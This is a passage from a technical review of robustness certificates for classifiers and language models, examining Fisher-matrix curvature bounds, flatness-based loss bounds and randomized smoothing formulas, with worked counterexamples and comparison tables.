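Comparisons between datasets are even less consistent. ResNet18 had a lower average λ on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten (0.51 against 0.82), but both attacks succeeded more often on Tiny-ImageNet. On the COVID-19 radiographs, λ was more than five times as high as on ImageNet, yet CW succeeded on 37% of the radiographs and 95% of the ImageNet images. The datasets differ in many ways besides the number of classes, so these results don't isolate its effect.

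Zhang and colleagues call their measure a diagnostic tool and say it isn't meant to replace attack-based tests. It also doesn't certify a prediction, which would require a proven limit on the error of the quadratic approximation and a proven minimum for the KL divergence needed to change the label. They do give a formula for the error limit, M × n^(3/2) × r³/6, where n is the number of input values and M is a limit on the third derivatives of the KL divergence. For an image with 150,528 values, this is about 9.7 million × M × r³, but they don't compute M. Instead, they measured the error on sample images and found that it was at most 0.33% of λ. However, the error should be compared with the predicted KL divergence, which also depends on the length of the perturbation, and measuring the error for some perturbations doesn't prove a limit for others.

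A large KL divergence doesn't imply a new label either. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, a follow-up from the same group, that a perturbation can raise the loss without changing the top class. They use F to create training examples by moving each image along the eigenvector for λ. This is a sensible use for a measure of sensitivity, but F gives the same score to the steps d and −d, and one of them may lead away from the decision boundary.

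### A missing factor of 2 and a claim that reverses

Zhang and colleagues also bound λ from the probabilities and the Jacobian. Their main text gives

λ ≤ max over k of p_k(1 − p_k) × ‖J‖²

where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J stretches a vector. Their appendix proves the same bound with an extra factor of 2 on the right, and only the appendix version is correct. Take two classes with probability ½ each, and let J be the identity matrix, so that each input coordinate is one logit. Then F has ¼ on its diagonal and −¼ elsewhere, and its largest eigenvalue is ½. The main-text bound gives ¼, while the appendix bound gives exactly ½.

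Several other papers agree with the appendix. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) proves that the largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ is at most 2p(1 − p), where p is the top probability. This bound never exceeds ½, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that ½ is the smallest constant that holds for all inputs. The error in the main text doesn't affect the experiments, which compute λ directly, but in a certificate, halving the curvature would make the radius √2 times too large.

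The second problem is that λ can be small even when a tiny perturbation can flip the prediction. For K equally likely classes, with J again the identity, the largest eigenvalue is 1/K. It falls from 0.5 with two classes to 0.1 with ten and 0.00001 with 100,000, although in every case the classes are exactly tied and the slightest change can decide the winner. Zhang and colleagues write that when the probabilities are nearly uniform, the variance is large and small perturbations can easily flip the prediction. Both are true for two classes, but with many classes the variance is small.

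Confident predictions can then look more fragile than ties. Suppose that the top class has 90% of the probability and the other classes share the rest equally. The largest eigenvalue is 0.09 × K/(K − 1):

| Classes | λ for an exact tie between all classes | λ for a 90% prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.090 |

With ten classes, the measure has the same value for the 90% prediction and the tie. With 1,000 classes, its value is 90 times higher for the 90% prediction, which indicates greater sensitivity. This is correct in terms of KL divergence, because the same logit changes can move the confident distribution further. But even a tiny logit change can change the label of the tied prediction.

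Zhang and colleagues describe the same effect in their appendix. When the number of classes K is large and the classes have roughly equal probabilities, the softmax function stretches changes by a factor of at most about 2/K. They apply similar reasoning to the softmax in attention, and drop a term from their bound for an image transformer because its input is a long sequence of image patches. Dropping the term depends on the assumption of equal probabilities. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) shows that the factor approaches ½ as two entries approach half the probability each, however many other entries there are.

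### The least KL divergence that can produce a tie

To turn a limit on the KL divergence into a radius, we need to know how much divergence a label change requires. Let a be the top class's probability and b the runner-up's. Any continuous path to a new label passes through a tie, so the threshold is the smallest KL divergence from the original distribution to one in which the original top class ties with another.

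Suppose that the two leading classes end with a combined probability T, split equally. The other classes keep their proportions, because changing them would only add to the divergence. The part of the KL divergence that depends on T is then

−(a + b) × ln(T/2) − (1 − a − b) × ln(1 − T)

This is smallest at T = a + b. The cheapest tie therefore leaves every other class alone and gives each of the two leaders (a + b)/2. Its KL divergence is

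a × ln(2a/(a + b)) + b × ln(2b/(a + b))

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, prove this formula while studying classifiers that discard some of their noisy samples before voting. They also show that the threshold rises with a and falls with b. The runner-up therefore always has the lowest threshold for a tie, so no other class needs checking.

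At a fixed ratio a:b, the threshold is proportional to a + b, the total probability of the top two classes, because multiplying both by the same number leaves the ratios inside the logarithms unchanged. With two classes at 10/11 and 1/11, a tie needs a KL divergence of at least 0.389. If the top token has probability 1% and the runner-up 0.1%, the ratio is still 10:1 and the margin is still ln 10, but the threshold falls to 0.0043. Most of the probability belongs to other tokens, so even swapping the top two tokens' probabilities would barely change the distribution as a whole.

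### An example with nearly 10,000 classes

The simplest way to build a radius from F is to set ½λr² equal to the threshold and solve for r:

r = √(2 × threshold / λ)

Suppose a model's input is a single number t, currently 0. Class A always has a logit of 3, class B has a logit of t, and 9,979 other classes always have a logit of 0. The predicted label changes at t = 3, when B overtakes A. Decreasing t never changes the label, so the robust radius is exactly 3.

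At t = 0, the sum of e raised to each logit is about 10,000, so A has a probability of 0.2009% and B has 0.0100%. The threshold for a tie is 0.001059. Only B's logit depends on t, with a slope of 1, so F is the single number p_B(1 − p_B), or about 0.0001. The formula gives a radius of 4.60, which is unsound because the model already predicts B at t = 4.

The error comes from treating F as constant. B's probability grows almost in proportion to e^t, and F grows with it, reaching 20 times its starting value by t = 3. At that point, the quadratic formula gives a KL divergence of 0.00045, but the true value is 0.00161.

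A sound radius requires an upper bound on the curvature along the whole path. The logits in this example are linear in t, so F is the exact curvature of the KL divergence at every point. Since p(1 − p) is never more than ¼, we can replace λ with ¼. The radius is then √(8 × 0.001059), or 0.092, which is sound but about 33 times too small. The margin between A and B starts at 3 and falls at a rate of 1, so the exact radius is 3.

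Removing the 9,979 other classes separates the two failures:

| | Classes A and B only | With 9,979 other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 95.3% | 0.2009% |
| Probability of B | 4.7% | 0.0100% |
| KL threshold for a tie | 0.502 | 0.001059 |
| F at t = 0 | 0.0452 | 0.0001 |
| Radius from F at t = 0 | 4.72 (unsound) | 4.60 (unsound) |
| Radius with curvature at most ¼ | 2.00 | 0.092 |
| Radius from the margin | 3 | 3 |

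The radius from F at the starting point is unsound in both columns, so the number of classes does not cause that failure. The sound radius is two thirds of the true value with two classes and becomes much smaller when the others are added. Adding them leaves the ratio between A and B unchanged but lowers their combined probability from 1 to 0.0021, which multiplies the threshold by 0.0021 and the radius by its square root, 0.046.

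Tighter bounds recover some of the loss. F stays low enough within a distance of about 1.84 to certify that radius. Computing the exact KL divergence for every t gives a radius of 2.66. This is still short of 3 because the tie with the smallest KL divergence would lower A's probability as well as raise B's, while changing this input affects almost only B's. Khilji and colleagues also consider the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the new distribution to the old, which never gives a smaller radius under the same curvature limit. Here it increases the radius only from 0.092 to 0.0985.

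In a real network, a tighter limit on F requires limits on the probabilities throughout the region around the input. Those usually come from limits on the logits, which already let us check directly whether another class's logit could exceed the top one.

### Curvature at a prompt and along a path

F can also grow between two inputs in language models. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) tested whether F can predict which small rewordings of a prompt change a model's reply most. They wrote messages to a fictional bank's chatbot, chose 200 of them, and made 50 variants of each by replacing one token with a near neighbour in embedding space. They compared several distances between the original and the variant with the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, averaged over both directions.

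The table shows how well each distance ranked the 50 variants of a message. The scores are rank correlations averaged over all 200 messages. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation.

| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| F at the original prompt | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| F along the path to the variant | 0.90 | 0.94 |

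For the last row, Cavanagh and colleagues moved in a straight line through embedding space from the original token to its replacement and added up √(dᵀFd) over short steps. F at the original prompt alone was barely better than plain distance for Qwen3, the more modern of the two models, because F changes a great deal along the path. Near the middle, √(dᵀFd) was typically about 1.6 times its average at the two ends for Qwen3 and 4.15 times for GPT-2. The curvature is the square of that quantity, so in GPT-2 it was about 17 times as high near the middle as at the ends.

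Replacing "you" with "Vous" in the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down" made Qwen3 answer entirely in French, the largest change among the 50 variants. This variant ranked 26th by F at the original prompt but second by the measurement along the path. A radius based on F at the original prompt would have missed much of the model's sensitivity to that substitution.

Measuring the path requires running the model on the variant and on several points in between, so it takes more computation than a single ordinary run on the variant, which gives the exact answer. Cavanagh and colleagues suggest using the geometry to study models and choose test cases, but they don't prove a radius. They sampled F at only six points per path, so they could have missed a peak between those points. They also measured changes in the distribution, not whether the most probable token changed.

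### The sound version against the margin

For a deep network, limiting F along a path through input space isn't enough to limit the KL divergence by the quadratic formula, because the network's own curvature contributes away from the starting point. We can avoid this problem by following a straight line between the old and new logits instead. In logit space the curvature of the KL divergence is exactly diag(p) − ppᵀ, whose largest eigenvalue never exceeds ½. If the logits move by a distance of at most L × r, the KL divergence is at most ¼ × L² × r², so no label change can occur before

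r = 2√threshold / L

This certificate is sound for any network with a proven Lipschitz constant L for its logits, including a ReLU network. The same constant also gives a second certified radius, m/(√2 × L), where m is the margin between the top two classes. The second radius is always larger than the first.

The comparison takes two steps. First, the threshold equals a + b times the threshold for a two-class prediction with the same ratio between the leaders. Second, in the two-class case a tie requires the margin to fall by m, and the curvature with respect to the margin is at most ¼, so the two-class threshold is at most m²/8. Putting these together,

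radius from KL ≤ √(a + b) × radius from the margin

This inequality depends on the combined probability of the top two classes, not on the number of classes. If those two hold nearly all the probability, the KL radius may be almost as large as the margin radius. For the token with 1% probability against a runner-up with 0.1%, the KL radius can be at most 10.5% of the margin radius. With L = 1, the KL radius is 0.13 and the margin radius is 1.63.

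A limit on the KL divergence protects more than the label because it restricts how far the whole output distribution can move. This matters when software samples tokens at random.

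## Can a bound on the loss certify a label?

Training a classifier usually means lowering its cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. A probability of 2/3 gives a loss of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Some certificates limit how much a perturbation can raise this loss. Such a limit can also certify the label when there are two classes, but often can't when there are many, because the loss depends only on the correct class's probability and not on how close the nearest rival is.

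### Relative flatness

Many researchers suspect that a network is more reliable when training ends at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Curvature alone is a poor measure of flatness because, in a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's changes the curvature but leaves every output the same. In 2021, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues addressed this problem by introducing relative flatness, a measure that combines the curvature of one layer with the size of its weights.

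Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, use a simplified version for the last layer. They call it relative sharpness, because a high value means a sharply curved loss. If W has one row of weights per class, h is the vector of features and p_k is the probability of class k, then

κ = ‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − sum of all p_k²)

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The product of the other two factors is the trace of the loss's Hessian with respect to W, which is the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights. When one class has nearly all the probability, the last factor is close to zero, so confident predictions tend to have a low κ.

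### Turning flatness into a radius

Walter and colleagues ask how far an input can move before the loss rises by more than a tolerance ε. They convert the change in the input into a change in the weights. Suppose the earlier layers stretch changes by a factor of at most L, and the features h have length at least r. Then an input change of size δ moves the features by a fraction Δ ≤ Lδ/r of their length. The new features equal h + ΔAh, where A is an orthogonal matrix that turns h to point in the direction of the movement. Since W(h + ΔAh) = (W + ΔWA)h, this movement has exactly the same effect on the logits as adding ΔWA to the weights W.

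The resulting loss increase has three parts: a slope term proportional to Δ, a curvature term of at most ½κΔ², and a remainder. For K classes and m features, they bound the remainder by KmL³Δ³/24. They drop the slope term because they assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Substituting Lδ/r for Δ gives

loss increase ≤ L²κδ²/(2r²) + KmL⁶δ³/(24r³)

The claimed radius is the largest δ for which the right-hand side is at most ε. The derivation assumes that no input is longer than 1. Opazo describes a further condition, high confidence in the true class, and a probability of 2/3 is high enough.

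The number of classes, K, appears directly in the cubic term. Even if κ were zero, the radius couldn't exceed (r/L²) × (24ε/(Km))^(1/3), so going from 10 classes to 100,000 divides this ceiling by about 22. K also affects the radius through ‖W‖², which sums the squared lengths of the classes' weight vectors. If each vector has length 1, ‖W‖² equals K.

Walter and colleagues also give a closed-form radius, but it includes a term proportional to K, which would make the radius grow as classes are added. This contradicts the bound from which they derive the formula. In their appendix, they swap two coefficients while simplifying the cubic equation, so finding the radius requires solving the bound directly.

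### Flatter networks with the same labels

Walter and colleagues write that they intend the bound mainly as an explanation of why flatness gives some robustness close to an input but not further away, not as a practically tight guarantee. Their experiments support that explanation.

One experiment multiplied the last-layer weights of trained image networks by a factor s. This changes the model's confidence but not the order of the logits, so every label stays the same. Larger factors made the networks flatter. A weak attack then moved CIFAR-10 images by up to 0.025 in l2 distance over 25 steps. As predicted, the loss rose less in the flatter networks. In an example with s = 50, the loss stayed almost constant up to a certain point and then rose sharply. Images with a lower κ tended to have wider flat regions around them, although this correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

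Scaling the logits never changes a label, so it can't change the robust radius either. The flatness can be misleading, as a stronger attack on ResNet-18 shows. Accuracy under attack was 0% at s = 1 and 93% at s = 100, yet the adversarial examples found at s = 1 also fooled the scaled networks every time. Flattening had hidden the slopes that the attack follows without removing the vulnerable inputs. Walter and colleagues say explicitly that the scaled networks are not robust.

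They also measured κ along the path of an attack. It rose until the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising, because the model had become confident in the wrong label. They call these flat regions of confident error the Uncanny Valley. κ rose and fell similarly in example runs of a prompt attack on the language models Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a simple threshold on κ distinguished clean images from adversarial ones with 92% accuracy, so κ may be useful for detecting attacks even though a low value doesn't indicate a correct label.

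Adversarial training, by contrast, made the flat regions of a ResNet about 20 times as wide. The trace of the Hessian barely reflected this improvement, at about 1.0 for the adversarially trained network and about 0.6 for the ordinary one.

### A slope that cancels only on average

Opazo's main objection is to the missing slope term. Training minimises the average loss over a dataset. At a minimum the average slope is zero, but the slopes at individual examples can be large if they cancel. For a single example, cross-entropy has no minimum at any finite weights (unless all the features are zero), because a larger margin always lowers the loss.

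The counterexample has two classes and a single feature, the input number x. The training set contains x = 1 three times, twice with label 1 and once with label 0. Class 0 has weight 0 and class 1 has weight ln 2, so the model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3 at x = 1. This matches the labels' frequencies and gives the lowest possible average loss. The slope of the loss with respect to class 1's weight is −1/3 at each example with label 1 and +2/3 at the example with label 0, so the three slopes add up to zero even though none of them is zero.

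When x moves from 1 to 0.99 on an example with label 1, the loss rises by 0.00232. In the formula, ‖W‖² is (ln 2)² = 0.480 and the sum of the squared probabilities is 5/9, so κ is 0.480 × 4/9 = 0.214. With L = 1, r = 0.99, K = 2 and m = 1, the quadratic term is 0.0000109 and the cubic term is 0.0000001. The actual increase is more than 210 times the sum of the two terms, so the claimed radius of 0.0299 for a tolerance of 0.0001 is invalid.

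This problem arises wherever the slope is not zero, because a small enough step in the steepest direction raises the loss roughly in proportion to the step's length, while an expression whose leading term is proportional to δ² shrinks much faster. High confidence doesn't help, because with two classes and fixed weights the slope is proportional to 1 − p and κ to p(1 − p), so both shrink at the same rate as p approaches 1.

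This first failure concerns the loss, since class 1 is still the most probable class when x moves to 0.99. But the same formula can give an invalid radius for the label. If inputs range from −1 to 1 and the tolerance is ln 2 − ln 1.5, or about 0.288, class 1 keeps at least half the probability as long as the bound holds. With r = 1, the formula then gives a radius of about 1.18. The two classes tie at x = 0, which is only 1 away, and class 0 is more probable for any negative x.

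### The same predictions with a different radius

Opazo's second objection is that κ depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the logits equally, so the probabilities don't change, but ‖W‖² does. Adding 10 to both weights in the counterexample raises κ from 0.21 to 95 and lowers the claimed radius from 0.0299 to 0.0014. Subtracting the average weight from both instead gives the lowest possible κ and a claimed radius of 0.0415.

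All three radii are too large, so the certificate is unsound. A certificate that varies in this way could still be sound if its largest radius were valid. Centring the weights removes the arbitrariness but overstates the radius even more, so it can't replace the missing slope term.

In ordinary networks the effect is modest. Opazo found that κ in five CIFAR-10 networks started 10% to 12% above its minimum, and that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, moved it closer to that minimum during training. Setting one class's weights to zero, another common convention, doubles κ on average compared with centred weights.

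The choice matters more when κ is part of the training objective, as in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025), which investigates whether flatness helps networks generalise. Opazo took five trained image networks and paired each with a copy that made the same predictions but had shifted weights that made κ 100 times as large. After one training step that included κ, the largest difference between the two networks' probabilities was at least 0.99 in every pair. With the centred version of κ, the differences were negligible.

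### Keeping the slope

Opazo's repaired bound works directly in feature space, keeps the slope, and replaces κ with a quantity that doesn't depend on the choice of weights. Let w_k be the weight vector of class k and y the true class. The slope of the loss is the vector

g = (sum of all p_k × w_k) − w_y

As with the Fisher matrix, the curvature in any direction is a variance under the model's probabilities, here of how far each class's weight vector extends in that direction. Let D be the largest distance between any two classes' weight vectors. The values then lie in an interval no longer than D, so their variance is at most D²/4. This holds for every set of probabilities, so the bound stays valid as the features move. Moving them by a distance ρ therefore gives

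loss increase ≤ ‖g‖ρ + (D²/8)ρ²

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving gives the certified radius:

ρ = 2ε / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²ε/2))

This is the quadratic formula for margins with ε in place of the margin and D²/4 as the curvature bound. Dividing ρ by a proven Lipschitz constant for the earlier layers gives a radius in input space. The derivation doesn't need a minimum of the loss, a minimum feature length or a cubic remainder.

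In the counterexample, ‖g‖ is (ln 2)/3 = 0.231 and D is ln 2 = 0.693. For a step of 0.01, the repaired bound allows an increase of 0.002317, and the actual increase is 0.002316. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the certified radius is about 0.00043, roughly 70 times smaller than the radius from the published formula.

K no longer appears in the bound, although D still depends on the whole vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, computing D directly requires comparing about five billion pairs of weight vectors. It is faster to find the largest distance between any weight vector and the average weight vector, then double it, which gives a value between D and 2D.

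Opazo tested both bounds on five CIFAR-10 networks and 2,048 test images, for a total of 10,240 model-image pairs. For each pair, Opazo moved the image's features in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

| Step, as a share of the features' length | Pairs whose loss rose by more than the curvature term ½κΔ² | Repaired bound divided by actual increase (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100% | 1.04 |
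| 0.01% | 100% | 1.39 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 4.91 |
| 0.3% | 100% | 12.6 |
| 1% | 98.34% | 38.0 |

The repaired bound held in every case, but it becomes loose as the step grows because it assumes the greatest possible curvature throughout, and a confident prediction has much less. A radius based on the curvature term alone allowed the loss to increase by more than the tolerance of 0.1 for 24.43% of the pairs.

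These figures don't directly test Walter and colleagues' full formula, because Opazo left out the cubic term. That term could cover some of the larger steps in a network with many features and a large L, but not very small steps, for which a cubic term is even smaller than a quadratic one. Opazo also ran the test entirely in feature space, so it gives no evidence about the size of the radii for actual images.

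### When a limit on the loss protects the label

A sound loss bound is useful in its own right. Walter and colleagues point out that a perturbation can sharply reduce a model's confidence without changing the label it predicts, and that a certificate for the label does not rule this out.

A bound on the loss also certifies the label if the tolerance is small enough to keep the true class on top. A loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) guarantees this, because the true class then has more than half the probability. The largest safe tolerance is therefore ln 2 minus the starting loss. In the counterexample, this tolerance is 0.288, and the repaired bound gives a radius of 0.99, just short of the true distance of 1. In the three-class linear example with input (2, 0), where A starts with 87.9% probability, the same method gives a radius of 0.41, which is sound but well below the robust radius of 1.2.

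A class can also rank first with a much higher loss. With K classes, the top class has a probability of at least 1/K, so its loss can be as high as ln K.

| Classes | Loss below which the class must be on top | Loss above which it can't be on top |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 6.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.69 | 11.51 |

With two classes, the loss determines the label except at an exact tie. With more classes, there is a range of losses for which the target class may or may not rank first, and this range widens as the number of classes, K, grows.

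Walter and colleagues use ln K to connect their loss tolerance to the label. They show that if a correct prediction's loss rises by more than ln K, its label must have changed. But certifying a label requires the converse, a guarantee that the label can't change while the increase stays small. Their lemma also assumes that every wrong prediction has a loss of at least ln K. This always holds for two classes but can fail for three. For example, if the true class has a probability of 45% and its rivals have 50% and 5%, the prediction is wrong, but its loss is 0.80, which is below ln 3 (about 1.10).

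The loss of a diffuse prediction starts above ln 2, so the largest safe tolerance is negative and the method gives no radius. This would be normal for a language model choosing among many plausible tokens. During generation there is no known correct token, so we compute the loss for the predicted one. If the top token has a probability of 0.011 and the runner-up 0.010, the starting loss is 4.51. If both probabilities then move to 0.0105, the tokens tie, but the loss has risen by only ln(0.011/0.0105), or about 0.047.

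The label can even change while the loss falls. If the top token's probability rises from 0.011 to 0.012 and the runner-up's from 0.010 to 0.013, the runner-up becomes the label, although the original token's loss has dropped by 0.087. Even a tolerance of ε = 0 would allow this change, so no choice of ε solves the problem.

Walter and colleagues mention that ε could also be set to the smallest loss increase among all perturbations that change the label. This would recover the usual definition of robustness, but finding this ε requires knowing which perturbations change the label, which is what a certificate is supposed to determine.

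### What κ measures when probability spreads

The factor 1 − sum of p_k² in κ is the chance that two tokens drawn independently from the distribution are different. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 − 1/K when all K tokens are equally likely. For diffuse predictions it is therefore close to 1, whether or not the top token has a clear lead over the second.

| Prediction | 1 − sum of p_k² | Smallest margin |
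|---|---|---|
| Two classes at 60% and 40% | 0.480 | 0.41 |
| Two classes at 50% each | 0.500 | 0 |
| One token at 1%, 990 at 0.1% each | 0.9989 | 2.30 |
| 991 equally likely tokens | 0.9990 | 0 |

The third prediction has by far the largest margin in the table, but its factor is almost the same as that of the 991-way tie. The largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix shrinks as probability spreads, because it measures curvature in a single direction. For K equally likely tokens, diag(p) − ppᵀ has K − 1 eigenvalues of 1/K each, which add up to almost 1. Their sum is a valid upper bound on the curvature in any one direction, but with 100,000 tokens it can be up to 99,999 times too large.

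Comparing the losses of two tokens works better than bounding the loss of one, because the difference between the losses is the margin between the tokens. The softmax normalizer is the only source of the curvature that D²/4 bounds, and it cancels in that difference. The exact feature-space radius can therefore be computed however widely the probability is spread.

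## Which smoothing formulas hold when no class has a majority?

The main randomized smoothing formula for the radius holds whether or not any class has a majority, but many papers use a simplified version that requires one. Smoothing works for any network because the known shape of the noise limits how fast the vote over noisy copies can change. Other certificates need a proven bound on the network's slope or curvature, and usable bounds are hard to find for language models.

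### A vote over noisy copies

The base classifier can be a network of any size or design. To classify an input x, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of x and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy. It then runs the base classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent label. A label's vote share is the probability that the base classifier assigns that label to a noisy copy. Users have to estimate the shares from samples, but the formulas are easiest to understand with exact shares.

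If the top label has share p_A and the runner-up has share p_B, Cohen and colleagues prove that the label can't change within an l2 distance of

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the normal quantile, the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, −0.253 for 0.4 and −1.282 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.4 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 1.028, or about 0.257.

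This radius applies to the smoothed classifier, so it protects only a system that takes the vote. If the vote shares stay the same, the radius grows in proportion to σ, but more noise makes inputs harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers correctly labelled 67% of unaltered images at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0, even though they trained each base classifier on images with the same level of noise used for smoothing.

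### The worst case is a half-space

The proof identifies the base classifier whose vote changes fastest among all those that could have produced the observed shares. If an attacker moves the input by a vector δ of length r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Some points become more likely to appear in the cloud and others less likely. The ratio of the new density to the old one at a point depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ. The further along it lies, the higher the ratio.

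The top class loses the most if its region contains the points whose density falls most. Those points form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. If the half-space has a share of p_A before the move, its share afterwards is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, guarantees that no other region with the same initial share ends up with less. A rival gains the most if its region is a half-space at the opposite end, and its share then becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for r gives the formula. In the example, a move of 0.257 lowers the top class from 40% to 22.1% and raises the rival from 10% to the same 22.1%.

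Equivalently, Φ⁻¹ of any class's share changes by at most r/σ when the input moves by r. The gap between two classes' quantiles therefore changes by at most 2r/σ. This limit is the same for every rival, so the runner-up has the smallest radius and no other class needs checking.

The class with the second-most votes may not have the second-highest logit. In the three-class linear example with input (2, 0), class B has the second-highest logit, but the boundary with class C is nearer. If we smooth that classifier with σ = 0.5, noisy copies of the input cross the nearer boundary far more often, so C gets about 0.8% of the votes and B gets almost none. The formula then gives about 1.2, which matches the robust radius. For two-class linear classifiers, Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing changes no labels and that the formula gives the exact robust radius for every σ.

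Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula is tight when the two shares are all that is known. For any move longer than the radius, some base classifier has exactly these shares and a smoothed label that changes. The construction places the top class and the runner-up in opposite half-spaces and all other classes in the slab between them. It needs p_A + p_B ≤ 1 so that the half-spaces don't overlap, but p_A doesn't have to be above one half. Because the slab can be divided among the other classes in any proportions, knowing their individual shares can't enlarge the radius.

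### Merging the rivals into one class

The runner-up can't have more than all the votes that the top class didn't get, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A. Substituting this limit into the formula gives a common shortcut:

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The shortcut is sound because it never gives a larger radius than the full formula. It also needs only the top class's share, which simplifies the statistics. According to a footnote in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021), most papers use it. However, it gives no radius when no class has a majority. The table compares the two formulas at σ = 0.5.

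| Top share | Runner-up's share | Full formula | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 60% | 5% | 0.475 | 0.127 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.257 | none |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.191 | none |

The formulas agree when the runner-up has all the remaining votes, as it always does with two classes. With many weak rivals, the shortcut gives much less than the available radius even when the top class has a majority (about a quarter of it in the third row). The last row has a larger radius than the 60:40 vote, although its winner has only 1% of the votes.

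*Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness* (2020) bounds the two shares separately for this reason and obtains larger radii. Separate bounds have less of an advantage when the number of samples is finite, because bounding many classes at once loosens each bound.

### Vote shares and softmax probabilities

The vote can be nearly unanimous even when the base classifier's prediction is diffuse. If a language model gives one token a probability of 1% and 990 others 0.1% each, the top token still gets the whole vote. As long as the noise rarely removes that token's lead, it wins nearly every vote, and even the shortcut gives a large radius. The vote becomes diffuse when the noise makes many different tokens come first.

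Smoothing can also average the softmax probabilities over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that the limit of r/σ on the change in each quantile holds for any base function with values between 0 and 1. The full formula therefore also applies to averaged probabilities. With averaging, diffuse predictions do produce diffuse averages, and the shortcut gives no radius for a token that averages 40%.

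Accounting for how much the scores vary from copy to copy, as well as their averages, can certify a much larger radius. Suppose the top token averages 40% and the runner-up 10%. On 99% of the copies, the top token scores at least 35%, and on 99% of them, each rival scores at most 15%. With σ = 0.5, the averages alone certify a radius of 0.257. The half-space bound can also be applied to the event "the top token scores at least 35%". After a move of 0.68, this event still has a probability of at least about 83.3%, so the top token averages at least 0.35 × 0.833 = 29.2%. Similarly, each rival still scores at most 15% on at least 83.3% of the copies. Even if it scored 100% on all the others, its average would be at most 29.2%. The certified radius is therefore about 0.68, more than twice as large. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* modifies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to certify average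 scores and the gaps between them.

### An exact quadratic certificate

The KL divergence gives another way to certify a smoothed classifier. Unlike the approximation based on the Fisher matrix, the quadratic formula for Gaussian noise is exact. If the centre of the noise moves by r, the KL divergence between the old and new noise distributions is

KL = r²/(2σ²)

The logarithm of the density ratio is linear in the position of the noisy copy, so no higher-order terms appear at any distance. By the data processing inequality, running both sets of noisy copies through the same base classifier can't increase the KL divergence between them. The KL divergence between the old and new vote shares is therefore at most r²/(2σ²), however irregular the network is.

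The label can't change until the limit on KL divergence reaches J, the smallest divergence that produces a tie between the top two classes. J depends only on those classes' shares, and the certified radius is σ√(2J). For shares of 2/3 and 1/3, J is 0.0566, so the radius is 0.168 when σ = 0.5.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018), the certificate uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α. A higher order gives more weight to points where one distribution is much denser than the other. Between two Gaussians with centres r apart, the Rényi divergence is α × r²/(2σ²), which is again exact. The least Rényi divergence that changes the top class is

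C = −ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = ((p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α))/2)^(1/(1−α))

and the radius is σ√(2C/α). Every order above 1 gives a valid radius, so we can take the largest. As α approaches 1, the result approaches the certificate from the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the new distribution to the old. Like the full Gaussian formula, Li and colleagues' certificate uses the top two shares and doesn't require a majority.

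The first smoothing certificate for ImageNet, by Lecuyer and colleagues, instead used differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. It guarantees that, for a suitable β and γ, a move of r satisfies

old share ≤ e^β × new share + γ

for every class, and the same with old and new swapped. Cohen and colleagues derive the resulting radius in their appendix. The next table compares all these certificates at σ = 0.5 when the top class has twice the runner-up's share.

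| Top two shares | Exact formula | KL | Rényi, best order | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.215 | 0.168 | 0.172 | 0.054 |
| 0.01 and 0.005 | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.039 |
| 0.00001 and 0.000005 | 0.038 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.029 |

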